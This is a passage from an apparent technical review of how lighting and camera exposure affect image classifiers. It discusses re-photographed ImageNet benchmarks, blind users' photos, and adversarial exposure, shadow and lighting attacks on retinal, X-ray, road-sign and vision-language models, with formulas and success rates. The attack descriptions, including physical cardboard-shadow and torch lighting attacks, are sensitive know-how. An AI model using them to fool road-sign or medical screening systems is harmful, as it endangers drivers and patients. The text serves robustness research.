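The fixed-setting column uses the one setting that gave the highest average across every model and both datasets, so it is not equivalent to the "best setting" for the screen. On the screen, ResNet-50 scored only 49.5% with the fixed setting, compared with 80.1% at the setting that suited the screen. The fixed-setting figure for prints therefore doesn't separate the accuracy lost to printing from the accuracy lost to exposure.

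The last column counts a picture as correct if the model recognised it at any of the 27 settings. This measure is generous because the model gets 27 chances at each picture. By this measure, ResNet-50 scored 92.4% on the screen, higher than on the original pictures, but only 63.1% on prints. At least 23 points of its loss on prints therefore remained whichever of the 27 settings the camera used, and must come from the printing, the re-photographing, the lighting or the gaps between settings. For DINOv2-g, only about two points remained. Its fall to 62.8% under auto-exposure was therefore mostly avoidable in principle, although it is harder to choose the right setting for each picture without knowing the answer.

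The 2025 paper also gives scores under three of the lighting conditions for one model, a ResNet-50 trained with extra image alterations. At one fixed camera setting, it scored 48.6% with one lamp at full strength, 36.1% with both at half strength and 20.8% with one at half strength. Under auto-exposure, the scores were 37.2%, 37.2% and 35.4%, so accuracy stayed steady but low as the light changed. Lighting from one side made little difference under auto-exposure, but this is weak evidence that uneven lighting is harmless, because a flat print has no raised parts to cast shadows.

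Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a photograph of a screen doesn't capture how light interacts with real three-dimensional objects. Prints do reflect light, but they are flat and motionless, so a wide aperture blurs no background and a slow shutter blurs no movement. Both datasets may therefore understate these side effects of changing the exposure. Every original was also a finished photograph with its own clipping and tone curve, so displaying or printing it can't restore the range of brightness that was in the scene. All the new photographs come from one model of camera, and Baek and colleagues warn that another could give different pictures at the same settings.

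These experiments tested image classifiers, not vision-language models. Baek and colleagues note that the large models in their tests share image networks and training data with vision-language models, and they expect the benefits of better camera settings to carry over, but they didn't test this. OpenCLIP-h, which learned from captioned pictures, lost about half its accuracy on auto-exposed prints, so training on captions doesn't guarantee tolerance of exposure and lighting changes. The DarkQA results for vision-language models support this conclusion.

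### Photographs by blind people

Pictures that people take for their own purposes avoid the artificial conditions of a test room. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari assembled 8,900 photographs that blind people had taken with their phones to find out what the pictures showed. Paid workers marked which of 200 ImageNet categories appeared in each one. Of the 7,147 pictures that had earlier notes on quality, at least two of five people had flagged 287 as too dark and 320 as too bright, or about 4% each.

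Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari ran 100 models on the dataset. For each fault, they plotted the models' accuracy on faulty pictures against their accuracy on clean ones, fitted a straight line, and measured how far it fell below the line of equal accuracy. The gap was 5.3 percentage points for dark pictures and 11.1 for bright ones. VOLO-d5, the most accurate model overall, scored 59.7% on clean pictures, 55.4% on dark ones and 53.1% on bright ones.

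These gaps are far smaller than the losses on ImageNet-ES, partly because the pictures were only as dark or bright as phones happened to make them, not at the extremes of a camera's range. The gaps are also uncertain, because with 287 pictures and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about six points either way. Using 100 models doesn't shrink this margin, because they all saw the same pictures. The gap for dark pictures could therefore be close to zero, while the gap for bright pictures is less likely to be due to chance. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari caution against drawing firm conclusions from so few examples.

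Two other features of the dataset make the comparison less reliable. Bright pictures may also be blurred or badly framed, so not all of the extra errors on them come from the light. And because any label needed only two votes out of five, a picture could count as both clean and faulty. Given the totals, at least 1,995 pictures must have counted as both, which probably makes the measured gaps too small.

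Lighting was only a small part of what made these photographs difficult to classify. Even on the clean ones, accuracy was 31.6 points lower than on ImageNet. People who can't see the screen photograph objects from unusual angles and distances, and the internet pictures used to train models include few photographs like these.

### Why edited tests can mislead

A model can improve on ImageNet-C without improving on photographs taken with a real camera. The clearest evidence concerns two training methods that alter pictures in software. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of a picture, and DeepAugment passes pictures through another network whose internal computations have been deliberately altered. Earlier studies had found that both methods make classifiers more robust.

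Baek and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a pretrained ResNet-50 on about 1,000 pictures. One was trained on pictures with simple changes to colour and tone, and the other on pictures with those changes plus AugMix and DeepAugment. The second version did 5.7 points better than the first on ImageNet-C but 1.3 points worse on ImageNet-ES.

A fall of 1.3 points on photographs of 1,000 originals could be due to chance. In *ImageNet-sES*, a later paper from the same university, Kim, Baek and Kim repeated the comparison with 800 training pictures. They also ran a version of it on the prints.

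| Experiment | ImageNet-C, without → with | Real camera, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues, screen | 51.7 → 57.4 | 50.4 → 49.1 |
| Kim and colleagues, screen | 51.3 → 57.9 | 50.0 → 49.6 |
| Kim and colleagues, prints | 51.1 → 54.9 | 12.1 → 12.5 |

The two methods improved accuracy on ImageNet-C every time. On real photographs, they lowered it slightly twice and raised it slightly once. This suggests that they didn't help, but it doesn't show that they did harm. The finding applies only to brief extra training on a small set. A ResNet-50 that had used both methods in its main training scored 53.3% on the screen under auto-exposure, compared with 32.2% for the ordinary version. However, Baek and colleagues list that model as also trained on more images, so the two methods may not explain its higher score.

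One likely reason for the mismatch is that ImageNet-C changes one thing at a time in a finished file, whereas a bad camera setting changes brightness, noise and clipping together. Kim and colleagues plotted the responses of a network's early layers to ImageNet-C pictures and real photographs on a two-dimensional map, and the ImageNet-C pictures formed groups well apart from the real photographs. The map covers only a few pictures, and distances on such maps are approximate, but the separation is consistent with the accuracy results.

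For 90 of the models, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari compared accuracy on ImageNet-C's brightness corruption with accuracy on bright phone pictures taken by blind people. Accuracy on the phone pictures was about 32 points lower. That gap overstates how poorly the synthetic test predicts real accuracy, because the models already scored 31.6 points lower on clean phone pictures than on ImageNet. A more informative measure is the trend across models, where each extra point on the synthetic test went with only about 0.7 of a point on the real pictures. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari suggest that some training methods fit ImageNet-C's corruptions too closely. In their tests, training on more data improved accuracy on the phone pictures beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicted, but methods designed for robustness did not.

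### Simulating the camera

Re-photographing thousands of pictures is slow, so Kim and colleagues tried to imitate the results with software. They used CycleGAN, a method that learns to convert pictures from one style to another without matched pairs. It trains one network to make an ordinary picture look as if it were shot at, for example, ISO 12,800 and f/5, and a second network to convert it back. The restored picture must be close to the original, which discourages the first network from changing what the picture shows. The researchers trained a separate converter on 200 pictures for each of ImageNet-ES's 128 training conditions. They then applied the converters to 800 new pictures, producing the 102,400 images in the ImageNet-sES dataset.

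The simulated pictures reproduced clipped highlights at long exposures and heavier noise at high ISO. To test whether they were useful, Kim and colleagues replaced half of a ResNet-50's training pictures with either real re-photographed pictures or simulated ones, then tested it on ImageNet-ES at camera settings absent from its training data. Real photographs raised accuracy from 49.6% to 55.5%, and simulated ones raised it to 54.7%. The simulation did less well on the prints, which had more varied lighting. There, real photographs raised accuracy from 12.3% to 17.6%, and simulated ones raised it to 16.0%.

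The simulation captured most of what the network could learn from the real photographs, but neither brought its accuracy close to the 86% it scored on the original pictures. The training and test photographs also came from the same camera and the same room, which favours both versions. In difficult conditions the converters sometimes changed a picture too little or gave it the wrong colours. They work on finished image files, not the sensor's raw values, so they learn what an overexposed photograph tends to look like without calculating how much light each pixel received. Kim and colleagues used the simulated pictures only for training and didn't check whether a model's accuracy on simulated pictures predicts its accuracy on real ones. That would have to be shown before a simulated exposure test could replace testing with real photographs.

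## How does the adversarial exposure attack on retinal images work, and what did it find?

An exposure attack searches for a change of brightness that fools a particular network, whereas the camera tests used exposures that researchers chose in advance. Cheng, Juefei-Xu and colleagues ran such a search on retinal photographs in *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (2020). The altered photographs nearly always fooled the network under attack. How often they fooled other networks depended heavily on the version of the attack, and the version closest to a real change of exposure did so only about one time in eleven.

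Retinal photography is difficult because light has to enter and leave through the pupil. Light also bounces inside the roughly spherical eye, which leaves shading on the picture. Most attacks on classifiers add fine noise, which doesn't resemble this shading. Cheng and colleagues therefore reasoned that an attack using smooth changes in brightness would reveal more about how networks handle bad exposures.

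### One multiplier for every pixel

The simplest version multiplies each pixel by its own factor. If X is the photograph and E is a map of factors of the same size,

attacked image = X ⊙ E

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. This is the formula for uneven illumination, except that a program picks the map. As in the standard attack, it maximises the loss J of the network φ for the correct grade y:

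maximise J(φ(X ⊙ E), y), with the size of E − 1 below ε

The limit ε keeps the factors close to 1.

The formula does not require neighbouring factors to be similar. Suppose ε allows a change of 10% and two neighbouring pixels of plain retina both have the value 120. If the loss rises when one gets brighter and the other darker, the program will set them to 132 and 108. Repeated over the whole picture, this produces speckle, whereas real lighting varies gradually across the retina. Cheng and colleagues therefore rejected the simple version as too noisy to represent a camera fault. They also said that photographs altered this way would rarely fool other networks, but their own results later contradict this.

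### Fusing darker and brighter copies

Photographers who are unsure of the right exposure often take the same picture several times, some brighter and some darker. This is called bracketing. Software can then fuse the shots, taking each area mainly from the one that exposed it best. Cheng and colleagues adapted this idea in their first full method, bracketed exposure fusion (BEF), but they choose the mixture that misleads the network. They also make all the copies from a single stored photograph:

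X_i = X × 2^(e_i)

Each e_i lies between −λ and λ. The 2020 paper gives neither the value of λ nor the number of copies, so the allowed exposure change, in stops, is unknown.

Take a pixel with the value 100 and three copies at −1, 0 and +1 stop. The copies have the values 50, 100 and 200. If the program gives them weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the fused value is

0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 200 = 120

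The weights must add up to 1. Because every copy is a multiple of the same picture, the three weights have the same effect as one multiplier, here 1.2. If all the weights are positive, that multiplier stays between 0.5 and 2. However, the paper's constraint doesn't rule out negative weights, which could push the multiplier outside this range.

Fusing each pixel separately would bring the speckle back, so BEF uses a Laplacian pyramid, which splits a picture into layers of finer and coarser detail. The software blurs the photograph, halves its width and height, and repeats the process on the smaller picture. At each step it stores the difference between the picture and an enlarged copy of the next smaller one. Three levels produce two layers of detail and one small, blurred picture. Enlarging the layers and adding them together recovers the original exactly.

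BEF fuses the copies separately at each level l, with a separate set of weight maps W:

fused level l = Σ_i W_i^l ⊙ (level l of X_i), where Σ_i W_i^l = 1 at every position

It then rebuilds the picture from the fused levels. The table uses a row of pixels across a microaneurysm to show why this removes speckle. The example has two layers, leaves out the shrinking step, and blurs each pixel by adding half its own value to a quarter of each neighbour's.

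| | Plain retina | Beside the lesion | Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 120 | 100 |
| Blurred layer | 120 | 115 | 110 |
| Detail layer | 0 | +5 | −10 |
| Rebuilt with the detail halved | 120 | 117.5 | 105 |
| Rebuilt with the detail doubled | 120 | 125 | 90 |

The detail layer is zero over plain retina, so multiplying it can't create speckle there. The program can brighten or darken plain retina only through the blurred layer. In the real pyramid, that layer has far fewer pixels, so enlarging it spreads each change over a wide area.

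A real change of exposure multiplies both layers by the same number, but BEF can change them separately. In the same example, BEF can leave the blurred layer alone and halve the detail, which cuts the lesion's contrast from 20 to 15, or double the detail, which raises the contrast to 30. It can do this to one lesion and not to another beside it. Part of what Cheng and colleagues call exposure is therefore a change of local contrast.

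### Replacing weights with small filters

Cheng and colleagues found that photographs altered by BEF rarely fooled other networks. They suggested that one weight per pixel was too simple to form the complicated patterns that would. Their second method, convolutional bracketed exposure fusion (CBEF), replaces each weight with a kernel, a small filter like those in a convolutional network:

fused level l = Σ_i K_i^l ⊛ (level l of X_i)

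Here ⊛ means that each pixel has its own kernel. With a 3 × 3 kernel and three copies, each pixel has 27 weights, which must add up to 1.

As in BEF, the copies are multiples of one picture, so the 27 weights reduce to a single 3 × 3 filter for each pixel. Such a filter can change the brightness, but it can also blur or sharpen. Applied directly to a one-pixel lesion with the value 100 on retina at 120, a filter of nine equal weights gives

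(100 + 8 × 120) / 9 = 117.8

The lesion now differs from the retina by only 2.2. A filter with 3 in the centre and −¼ in each of the eight other places increases the difference instead. It darkens the lesion to 3 × 100 − 2 × 120 = 60, which could turn a faint speck into an obvious dark spot. Both filters leave plain retina at 120, so neither changes the exposure.

### How the program finds the weights

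Cheng and colleagues start with kernels that leave each copy unchanged. The program then rebuilds the picture, runs it through the network, and calculates the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. It updates the weights with

new K = old K + α × sign(gradient of J with respect to K)

and repeats until it reaches a fixed number of steps. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every weight moves by the same amount α, up or down.

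Suppose that brightening the worked pixel would increase the loss. With the sum of the weights held at 1, shifting weight towards the 200 copy raises the loss, and shifting it towards the 50 or 100 copy lowers it, because both are below the current value of 120. A step of α = 0.01 changes the weights from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.19, 0.49 and 0.31. These add up to 0.99, and dividing them by 0.99 restores the sum to 1. The paper doesn't state how the program enforces this constraint, but division is the simplest way. The fused value rises from 120 to 121.7. This change is small, but the program updates every pixel at every level together, and many small changes can add up inside a network.

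### The test and the comparison attacks

Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on photographs from EyePACS, one of the largest collections of graded retinal photographs. They attacked three networks, ResNet-50, MobileNet and EfficientNet, each trained first on ImageNet and then on EyePACS. They describe the networks' accuracy as high but give no figures, and they don't state how many photographs they altered.

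Cheng and colleagues compare BEF and CBEF with six attacks that add a pattern to the image instead of multiplying its pixel values. The oldest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss. IFGSM takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. MIFGSM also carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, which steadies the search. TIFGSM, TIIFGSM and TIMIFGSM are translation-invariant versions of these three methods. They smooth the gradient across neighbouring pixels so that the pattern depends less on the exact features of one network. In the main comparison, all six attacks can change each pixel by up to 32 of the 255 levels.

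### White-box success and transfer

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the network and can calculate the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge of the network, but can build the altered photographs on a different network and hope that they also fool the intended one. If they do, the attack has transferred.

For example, when Cheng and colleagues used BEF to alter photographs to fool ResNet-50, ResNet-50 misgraded 98.6% of them. MobileNet misgraded only 9.5% of photographs altered in the same way. With CBEF, the figures were 99.6% and 84.6%. The table gives all the success rates, and its last column shows the best of the six comparison attacks for each row.

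| Attack built on | Tested on | BEF | CBEF | Best comparison attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | MobileNet | 9.5 | 84.6 | 62.9 |
| ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | 10.9 | 81.8 | 20.9 |
| MobileNet | MobileNet | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| MobileNet | ResNet-50 | 7.8 | 37.0 | 47.4 |
| MobileNet | EfficientNet | 8.1 | 82.9 | 21.6 |
| EfficientNet | EfficientNet | 98.1 | 99.6 | 100 |
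| EfficientNet | ResNet-50 | 9.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| EfficientNet | MobileNet | 8.7 | 47.1 | 32.2 |

In the white-box tests, all four comparison attacks that take repeated steps had a 100% success rate on each network, while the two single-step attacks reached only 10.5% to 20.2%. Many kinds of alteration, including changes in brightness, can evidently change the grade of nearly any photograph if the attacker has access to the gradient and enough freedom to alter the image.

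When adversarial images made using one network were tested on another, CBEF succeeded more often than every comparison attack in four of the six pairings. Plain IFGSM did better in the other two, both against ResNet-50. CBEF succeeded more than 80% of the time on EfficientNet, whichever other network was used to make the images, but never more than 37% of the time on ResNet-50. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

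One plausible reason for BEF's poor transfer is that it makes smaller changes. For example, two networks might have the same dark-spot filter but different biases, −15 in the first and −10 in the second. A microaneurysm produces a response of 20 in both before the bias is added. If an attack on the first network lowers that response to 14, the first network's filter outputs zero, but the second's still responds. Lowering it to 8 makes both output zero. An attack that stops once it has fooled one network may therefore leave others unaffected, whereas a cruder, stronger change is more likely to fool all of them.

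These figures date from 2020. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading*. Its abstract names the same three networks and again describes one public dataset, but gives no success rates. Unlike the 2020 abstract, it doesn't mention bracketed fusion or convolution. That may only be for brevity, but the final method and figures could differ from those from 2020.

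### How much the photographs changed

An attack is less of a threat if staff would reject the altered photograph on sight, so Cheng and colleagues used two automatic scores to judge this. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures in small windows, and identical pictures score 1. BRISQUE estimates how natural a picture looks without comparing it to the original, and a lower score means it looks more natural.

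BEF's SSIM never fell below 0.97 as Cheng and colleagues varied the step size from 0.005 to 0.1. The best comparison attack reached 0.95, and CBEF reached only about 0.7. These figures appear to be averages, because individual photographs in the paper fall outside them. One BEF example scores 0.958, and CBEF examples score 0.668 and 0.76. On BRISQUE, where lower is better, both exposure attacks scored around 20, beating all six comparison attacks. In one example, BEF scored 12.9, CBEF 25.9 and the best comparison attack 37.4. These results fit the design, since the pyramid suppresses the speckle that the other attacks leave behind.

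A uniform change of exposure gives a rough sense of what the SSIM figures mean. If software multiplies every stored value by k, and nothing clips, then

SSIM ≈ (2k / (1 + k²))²

leaving out two small constants in the full formula. Under the approximate tone curve, half a stop of extra light (k = 1.17) scores 0.98, one stop (k = 1.37) scores 0.91 and two stops (k = 1.88) score 0.69. By this measure, BEF changes a photograph about as much as a little over half a stop would, and CBEF about as much as two stops. The true equivalents are probably larger, because the missing constants and the black border around a retinal photograph both raise the score. Either way, the version that transfers well is also the one that alters the picture conspicuously.

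Cheng and colleagues say they chose the settings of all eight attacks to give similar image quality, taking both scores into account. But CBEF has a much worse SSIM score than the better comparison attacks, which weakens the comparison in the table. Some of CBEF's advantage in transfer may come from changing the photographs more.

The CBEF pictures mostly look overexposed, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that grading is sensitive to changes in exposure and to reduced contrast. That may be true, but the method also favours brightening. In the worked example, moving 0.1 of the weight from the original to the brighter copy adds 10 to the pixel's value, while moving it to the darker copy subtracts only 5. All the weights move by the same amount at each step, so the program can brighten a picture faster than it can darken one. The overexposed look is therefore weak evidence that networks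 cope worse with overexposure than with underexposure.

### The effect of pyramid levels and kernel size

Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of pyramid levels and the kernel size. A kernel of size 1 is a single weight, which makes the method BEF. One level means no pyramid. The next table gives the range of success rates on the attacked network, then the average and range over the six transfer pairings, all as percentages.

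| Levels | Kernel | Attacked network | Transfer, average | Transfer, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | 100 | 58 | 45.2–80.9 |
| 3 | 1 × 1 (BEF) | 98.1–99.7 | 9 | 7.8–10.9 |
| 5 | 1 × 1 | 84.2–96.2 | 8 | 6.6–10.7 |
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 100 | 43 | 29.3–76.3 |
| 3 | 3 × 3 (CBEF) | 99.6–100 | 60 | 24.9–84.6 |
| 5 | 3 × 3 | 88.9–98.9 | 39 | 25.2–59.7 |
| 1 | 5 × 5 | 100 | 44 | 27.5–71.2 |
| 3 | 5 × 5 | 94.9–99.9 | 35 | 15.7–62.2 |

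The most surprising result is in the first row, where the method uses one level and one weight per pixel. This makes it the same kind of attack as the simple multiplicative one, because the weights on the copies amount to one free multiplier at each pixel. Cheng and colleagues had said that such an attack would hardly transfer, but it averaged 58%, almost the same as CBEF. It did better than CBEF in three of the six pairings, including 80.9% against 47.1% when the attack was built on EfficientNet and tested on MobileNet.

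Adding the pyramid cut transfer from 58% to 9%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the pyramid makes the picture look better but weakens the attack. CBEF recovered the lost transfer by letting the program blur and sharpen the picture. So transfer was high when the changes were speckled or when the program could filter the picture, and low when it could make only smooth changes to brightness and local contrast. This is a reason to doubt that CBEF transfers because of its exposure changes.

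This isn't proof, because BEF also changed the pictures much less, and a smooth change as large as CBEF's might have transferred well. Running the attack with only the original copy would help separate the two explanations. Each pixel's kernel weights would then have to add up to 1, so the program could blur and sharpen but couldn't brighten a plain area. If that version transferred as well as CBEF, exposure would have contributed little. The paper reports no such test.

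The other rows show no steady trend. With 3 × 3 kernels, attacks built on ResNet-50 and tested on MobileNet succeeded 31.2% of the time with one level, 84.6% with three and 25.2% with five. CBEF's best results therefore seem sensitive to the choice of settings. The paper doesn't give image-quality scores for each combination, so it's unclear whether three levels with a 3 × 3 kernel work best because of the method or because that combination distorts the photographs more.

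### Does the result apply to ordinary exposure faults?

Cheng and colleagues present the attack as evidence that camera exposure threatens automated screening. The argument has some merit, because BEF's images contain no obvious noise and stay close to the originals by SSIM, yet they change nearly every attacked grade. A network's accuracy on ordinary test photographs therefore doesn't rule out failures from small, smooth changes in brightness and contrast.

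These results are much weaker evidence of what happens with a badly set camera. A uniform exposure error has only one parameter, the e in 2^e, whereas BEF adjusts about a million weights for a 512 × 512 photograph with three copies and three levels, and CBEF adjusts about nine million. A search over that many weights can find a failure that a real fault would almost never produce, so BEF's success rate of 98.1% to 99.7% is not an error rate for badly exposed photographs. For comparison, the ordinary ResNet-50 that Baek and colleagues tested on photographs of a screen kept most of its accuracy within two stops of its best setting.

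The 2020 paper did not test random smooth brightness maps matched to BEF's SSIM, or plain exposure changes of one or two stops. Counting how many grades the random maps changed would have made the result easier to interpret, especially for BEF's transfer to other models. BEF's transfer rates of 7.8% to 10.9% are close to the 7.4% to 14.8% of the two single-step comparison attacks. Perhaps about a tenth of the photographs are so near the boundary between two grades that almost any small change will alter their grade. If random maps also changed about 9% of the grades, the search would have contributed nothing to BEF's transfer, and that 9% would be more useful to a clinic than the 99%.

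The attack also differs from a real exposure change because it multiplies the stored values in a finished image file, and the paper doesn't mention undoing the tone curve first. Under the approximate curve, doubling a stored value takes about 2.2 stops of extra light, so one "stop" in the attack equals more than one stop on a clinic's camera. The edited copies also lack the sensor noise of a photograph that was actually underexposed and the extra shadow detail that a longer exposure would pick up.

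No clinician looked at the altered photographs either. The attack counts as successful whenever the network's grade differs from the original, even if the program has erased the lesions that grade was based on. A human grader might then also give the new grade, and the altered picture would be at fault, not the network. A high SSIM doesn't rule this out, because it averages over the whole photograph. Ten microaneurysms of nine pixels each cover only 90 of the 262,144 pixels in a 512 × 512 picture, so an attack could remove all ten, and with them every sign of grade 1 disease, while hardly changing the score.

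The success rate also counts all wrong grades equally. A change from grade 0 to grade 1 counts as much as one from grade 4 to grade 0, although only the second would keep a patient from seeing a specialist. In the paper's opening example, the attack makes ResNet-50 grade a healthy retina as moderate disease, which would mean an unnecessary referral. Such errors may well be common, because 760 of every 1,000 people screened in WHO's illustrative population have no retinopathy, and an attack on their photographs can only raise the grade. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many successful attacks caused disease to be missed, so we can't estimate the loss of sensitivity from their figures.

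The transfer rates come from three networks trained on ImageNet and then on the same collection of retinal photographs, so the networks probably rely on many of the same features. The attack might transfer much less well to a different network that a screening company had trained on its own clinics' photographs. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a system in clinical use, or any network trained on a different set of retinal photographs.

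## What do other attacks with light and shade add?

Several other attacks adjust far fewer numbers than the retinal exposure attack, and some imitate a lens or use real shadows. They help separate failures that ordinary lighting could cause from failures that need edits no camera would make. A search limited to the formula for a lens made networks misclassify only 9% to 21% of one set of photographs. But real shadows made a road-sign classifier fail in nearly every frame of a video, so physically possible changes can still cause frequent errors. None of these attacks used retinal photographs.

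### Smooth shading across the picture

Medical scanners often record one part of an image brighter than another, a gradual variation that engineers call a bias field. Tian, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition*, searched for bias fields that make networks misread chest X-rays. As with uneven illumination, each pixel gets its own multiplier B, but a smooth formula links the multipliers:

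log B(u, v) = the sum of terms a × u^t × v^l

Here u and v are the pixel's coordinates, and the program adjusts the coefficients a, of which there are about 50. Low powers of u and v produce gentle shading, and higher powers, up to a total degree of ten, add more bends. The program can also warp the field slightly by moving a 16 × 16 grid of control points. It maximises the network's loss, minus penalties for large coefficients and strong warping.

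Tian and colleagues trained three networks on a collection of 5,863 X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia, and each was 88% or 89% accurate. The attack succeeded on 34% to 39% of X-rays, whereas most of the noise-based attacks they tried succeeded on every X-ray. Removing the lowest powers from the formula cut the success rate on ResNet-50 from 38% to 19%. The broadest shading therefore seems to matter, although the attack may have weakened just because the field had fewer terms.

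The paper doesn't report how much the fields brightened or darkened the X-rays. For magnetic resonance images, *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) gives the usual variation as 10–20% across the image. A similar limit for X-rays would have shown how many of the failures needed only normal shading.

Vignetting, the darkening of a photograph towards its corners, has a better-understood physical cause. In *AVA* (2021), Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues multiplied each pixel by three factors:

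multiplier = A × G × T, where A = 1 / (1 + (R/f)²)² and G = 1 − αR

R is the distance from the centre of the picture and f is the focal length. At a distance of half the focal length, A is 1/1.25², or 0.64, a loss of about two-thirds of a stop. G darkens the edges further, and T accounts for camera tilt. The first version of the attack adjusts only f, α and two tilt angles. On a set of photographs released in 2017 for research on attacks, it fooled four networks between 9% and 21% of the time. On two sets of smaller pictures, the figures were 6–13% and 22–34%.

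The second version lets the program set G separately at every pixel, and penalises departures from the lens formula only in a central region. The success rate on the 2017 photographs rose to between 97% and 99%. Nearly all of that success therefore came from patterns that the lens formula can't produce, and judging the danger from dark corners by the higher figure alone would badly overestimate it.

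### Changing lightness by value

The adversarial lightness attack ignores a pixel's position and looks only at how light it is. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *ALA*, replaced every lightness value using one curve F for the whole picture:

new lightness = F(old lightness)

The curve consists of 64 straight pieces, and the program adjusts their slopes. If every slope is positive, lighter areas stay lighter than darker ones, as they do under a camera's tone curve. This version fooled ResNet-50 on 84% of 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The final version allows negative slopes too and starts from random slopes. It also limits the range of lightness to keep the picture looking natural. It fooled four networks between 96% and 99% of the time.

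The 84% doesn't mean that ordinary tone curves are that dangerous, because a manufacturer's curve is smooth and doesn't bend sharply at the exact brightness of a lesion. If a microaneurysm has a value of 100 and the retina around it has a value of 120, about five of the attack's 64 pieces lie between them, since each piece covers about four levels. A program can make those five pieces nearly flat, which almost erases the lesion while keeping the order of light and dark. With negative slopes, it can turn the dark spot into a bright one.

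### Real shadows and lamps

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, attacked road-sign classifiers with a triangular shadow:

new lightness = k × old lightness inside the triangle, and no change outside it

They set k to 0.43, the average they measured in photographs of real shadows. For a mid-grey surface, this is about two and a half stops less light. The program moves the triangle's three corners to lower the classifier's confidence in the right answer. It needs the classifier's scores but not its weights. In edited pictures, the attack succeeded on 98% of American signs and 90% of German ones. With a weak shadow, where k was 0.7, it still succeeded on 73% of the American signs and 67% of the German ones.

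Zhong and colleagues then cut the shape from cardboard and cast a real shadow on a 25 mph sign. As a camera moved towards the sign, the classifier got all 220 video frames wrong, and in 96% of them it classified the sign as 35 mph. In a dark stairwell lit by a torch, it misclassified four signs in 95% to 100% of frames. This is strong evidence that light alone can cause the failure outside a computer. However, the tests covered only a few signs, and the researchers marked the sign's position by hand in each outdoor frame. They also report that the attack needs one strong light source and works poorly with several.

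Huang and colleagues tried something similar with 50 everyday objects. They photographed each object, computed a misleading version with a simpler curve, then arranged the lighting to imitate that version and took a second photograph. ResNet-50 misclassified 80% of the objects. They don't report how many it would have misclassified if the lamps had been rearranged at random, so it is unclear how much the search contributed.

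Two later attacks target vision-language models. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, describe a scene's lighting as the sum of several soft spots, each with a position, strength and radius:

light at a point = the sum of strength × exp(−distance² / (2 × radius²))

An image generator then redraws the photograph under that lighting, and a search adjusts the lamps to lower the model's confidence. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, use one triangle of coloured light defined by nine numbers. They designed it so that anyone can reproduce it with a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a cut-out template.

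Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks on edited versions of 300 photographs, using four versions of CLIP. The models correctly classified 93% to 98% of the originals. Shadows lowered their accuracy by 3 to 16 percentage points, the redrawn lighting by 14 to 51, and the coloured triangle by 62 to 82. The two strongest attacks don't test brightness alone, because the generator that redraws the lighting may also redraw details, and the coloured triangle changes hue. The shadow attack did much less damage here than on road signs. CLIP may tolerate shadows better, but the difference may also arise because a road-sign classifier is given a tight crop of the sign, with no other objects to help identify it.

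### How the attacks compare

The table gives success rates as percentages. For vignetting it uses the 2017 photographs, and for lightness the ImageNet ones.

| Attack | What the search adjusts | Attacked network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias field | About 50 coefficients and a grid | 34–39 | 6–20 |
| Vignetting, lens formula | 4 numbers | 9–21 | 3–7 |
| Vignetting, free mask | Every pixel | 97–99 | 16–29 |
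| Lightness, order kept | 64 slopes | 84 | 12–24 |
| Lightness, final version | 64 slopes | 96–99 | 19–45 |
| Shadow on road signs | 3 corners | 90–98 | Not reported |

A lens can produce the first kind of vignetting, and cardboard can produce the shadow. The bias field has a realistic shape but an unknown strength. A free mask or a curve that reverses light and dark is mostly an image-editing effect. Even attacks that use real light can be hard to carry out, because they often depend on particular lighting and surroundings, as *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) notes. Researchers using projectors have tried to overcome this. *CAPAA* (2025) optimises one pattern against several classifiers and camera positions, and *VIPA* (2026) checks its patterns from 20 random viewpoints. A retinal camera supplies its own light through the pupil, so gradual shading is a more realistic concern in a clinic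 than cardboard or projectors.

Researchers have largely not tested whether people would notice the changes. The papers on bias fields, vignetting and lightness rely on automatic scores of image quality, and Zhong and colleagues judged the shadows natural without a formal test on viewers. *Light as Deception* (2025) points out that viewers normally have no original for comparison, so a large change can pass unnoticed if it looks natural. This matters to an attacker, but for an accidental fault it matters more whether staff would retake the photograph, which none of these papers examined.

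Transfer was well below success on the attacked network in every case that researchers tested. With the lens formula, though, success on other networks was typically about a third of the original rate, compared with about a fifth for the free mask. The bias fields also transferred better than the noise-based attacks, none of which exceeded 3%. Tian and colleagues conclude that smooth changes expose weaknesses that networks share. That is plausible, but as with BEF, some of the shared failures may simply be borderline pictures. (The text of the vignetting paper quotes transfer rates of 37% to 41% for the free mask, which contradict its own table; the figures here come from the table.)

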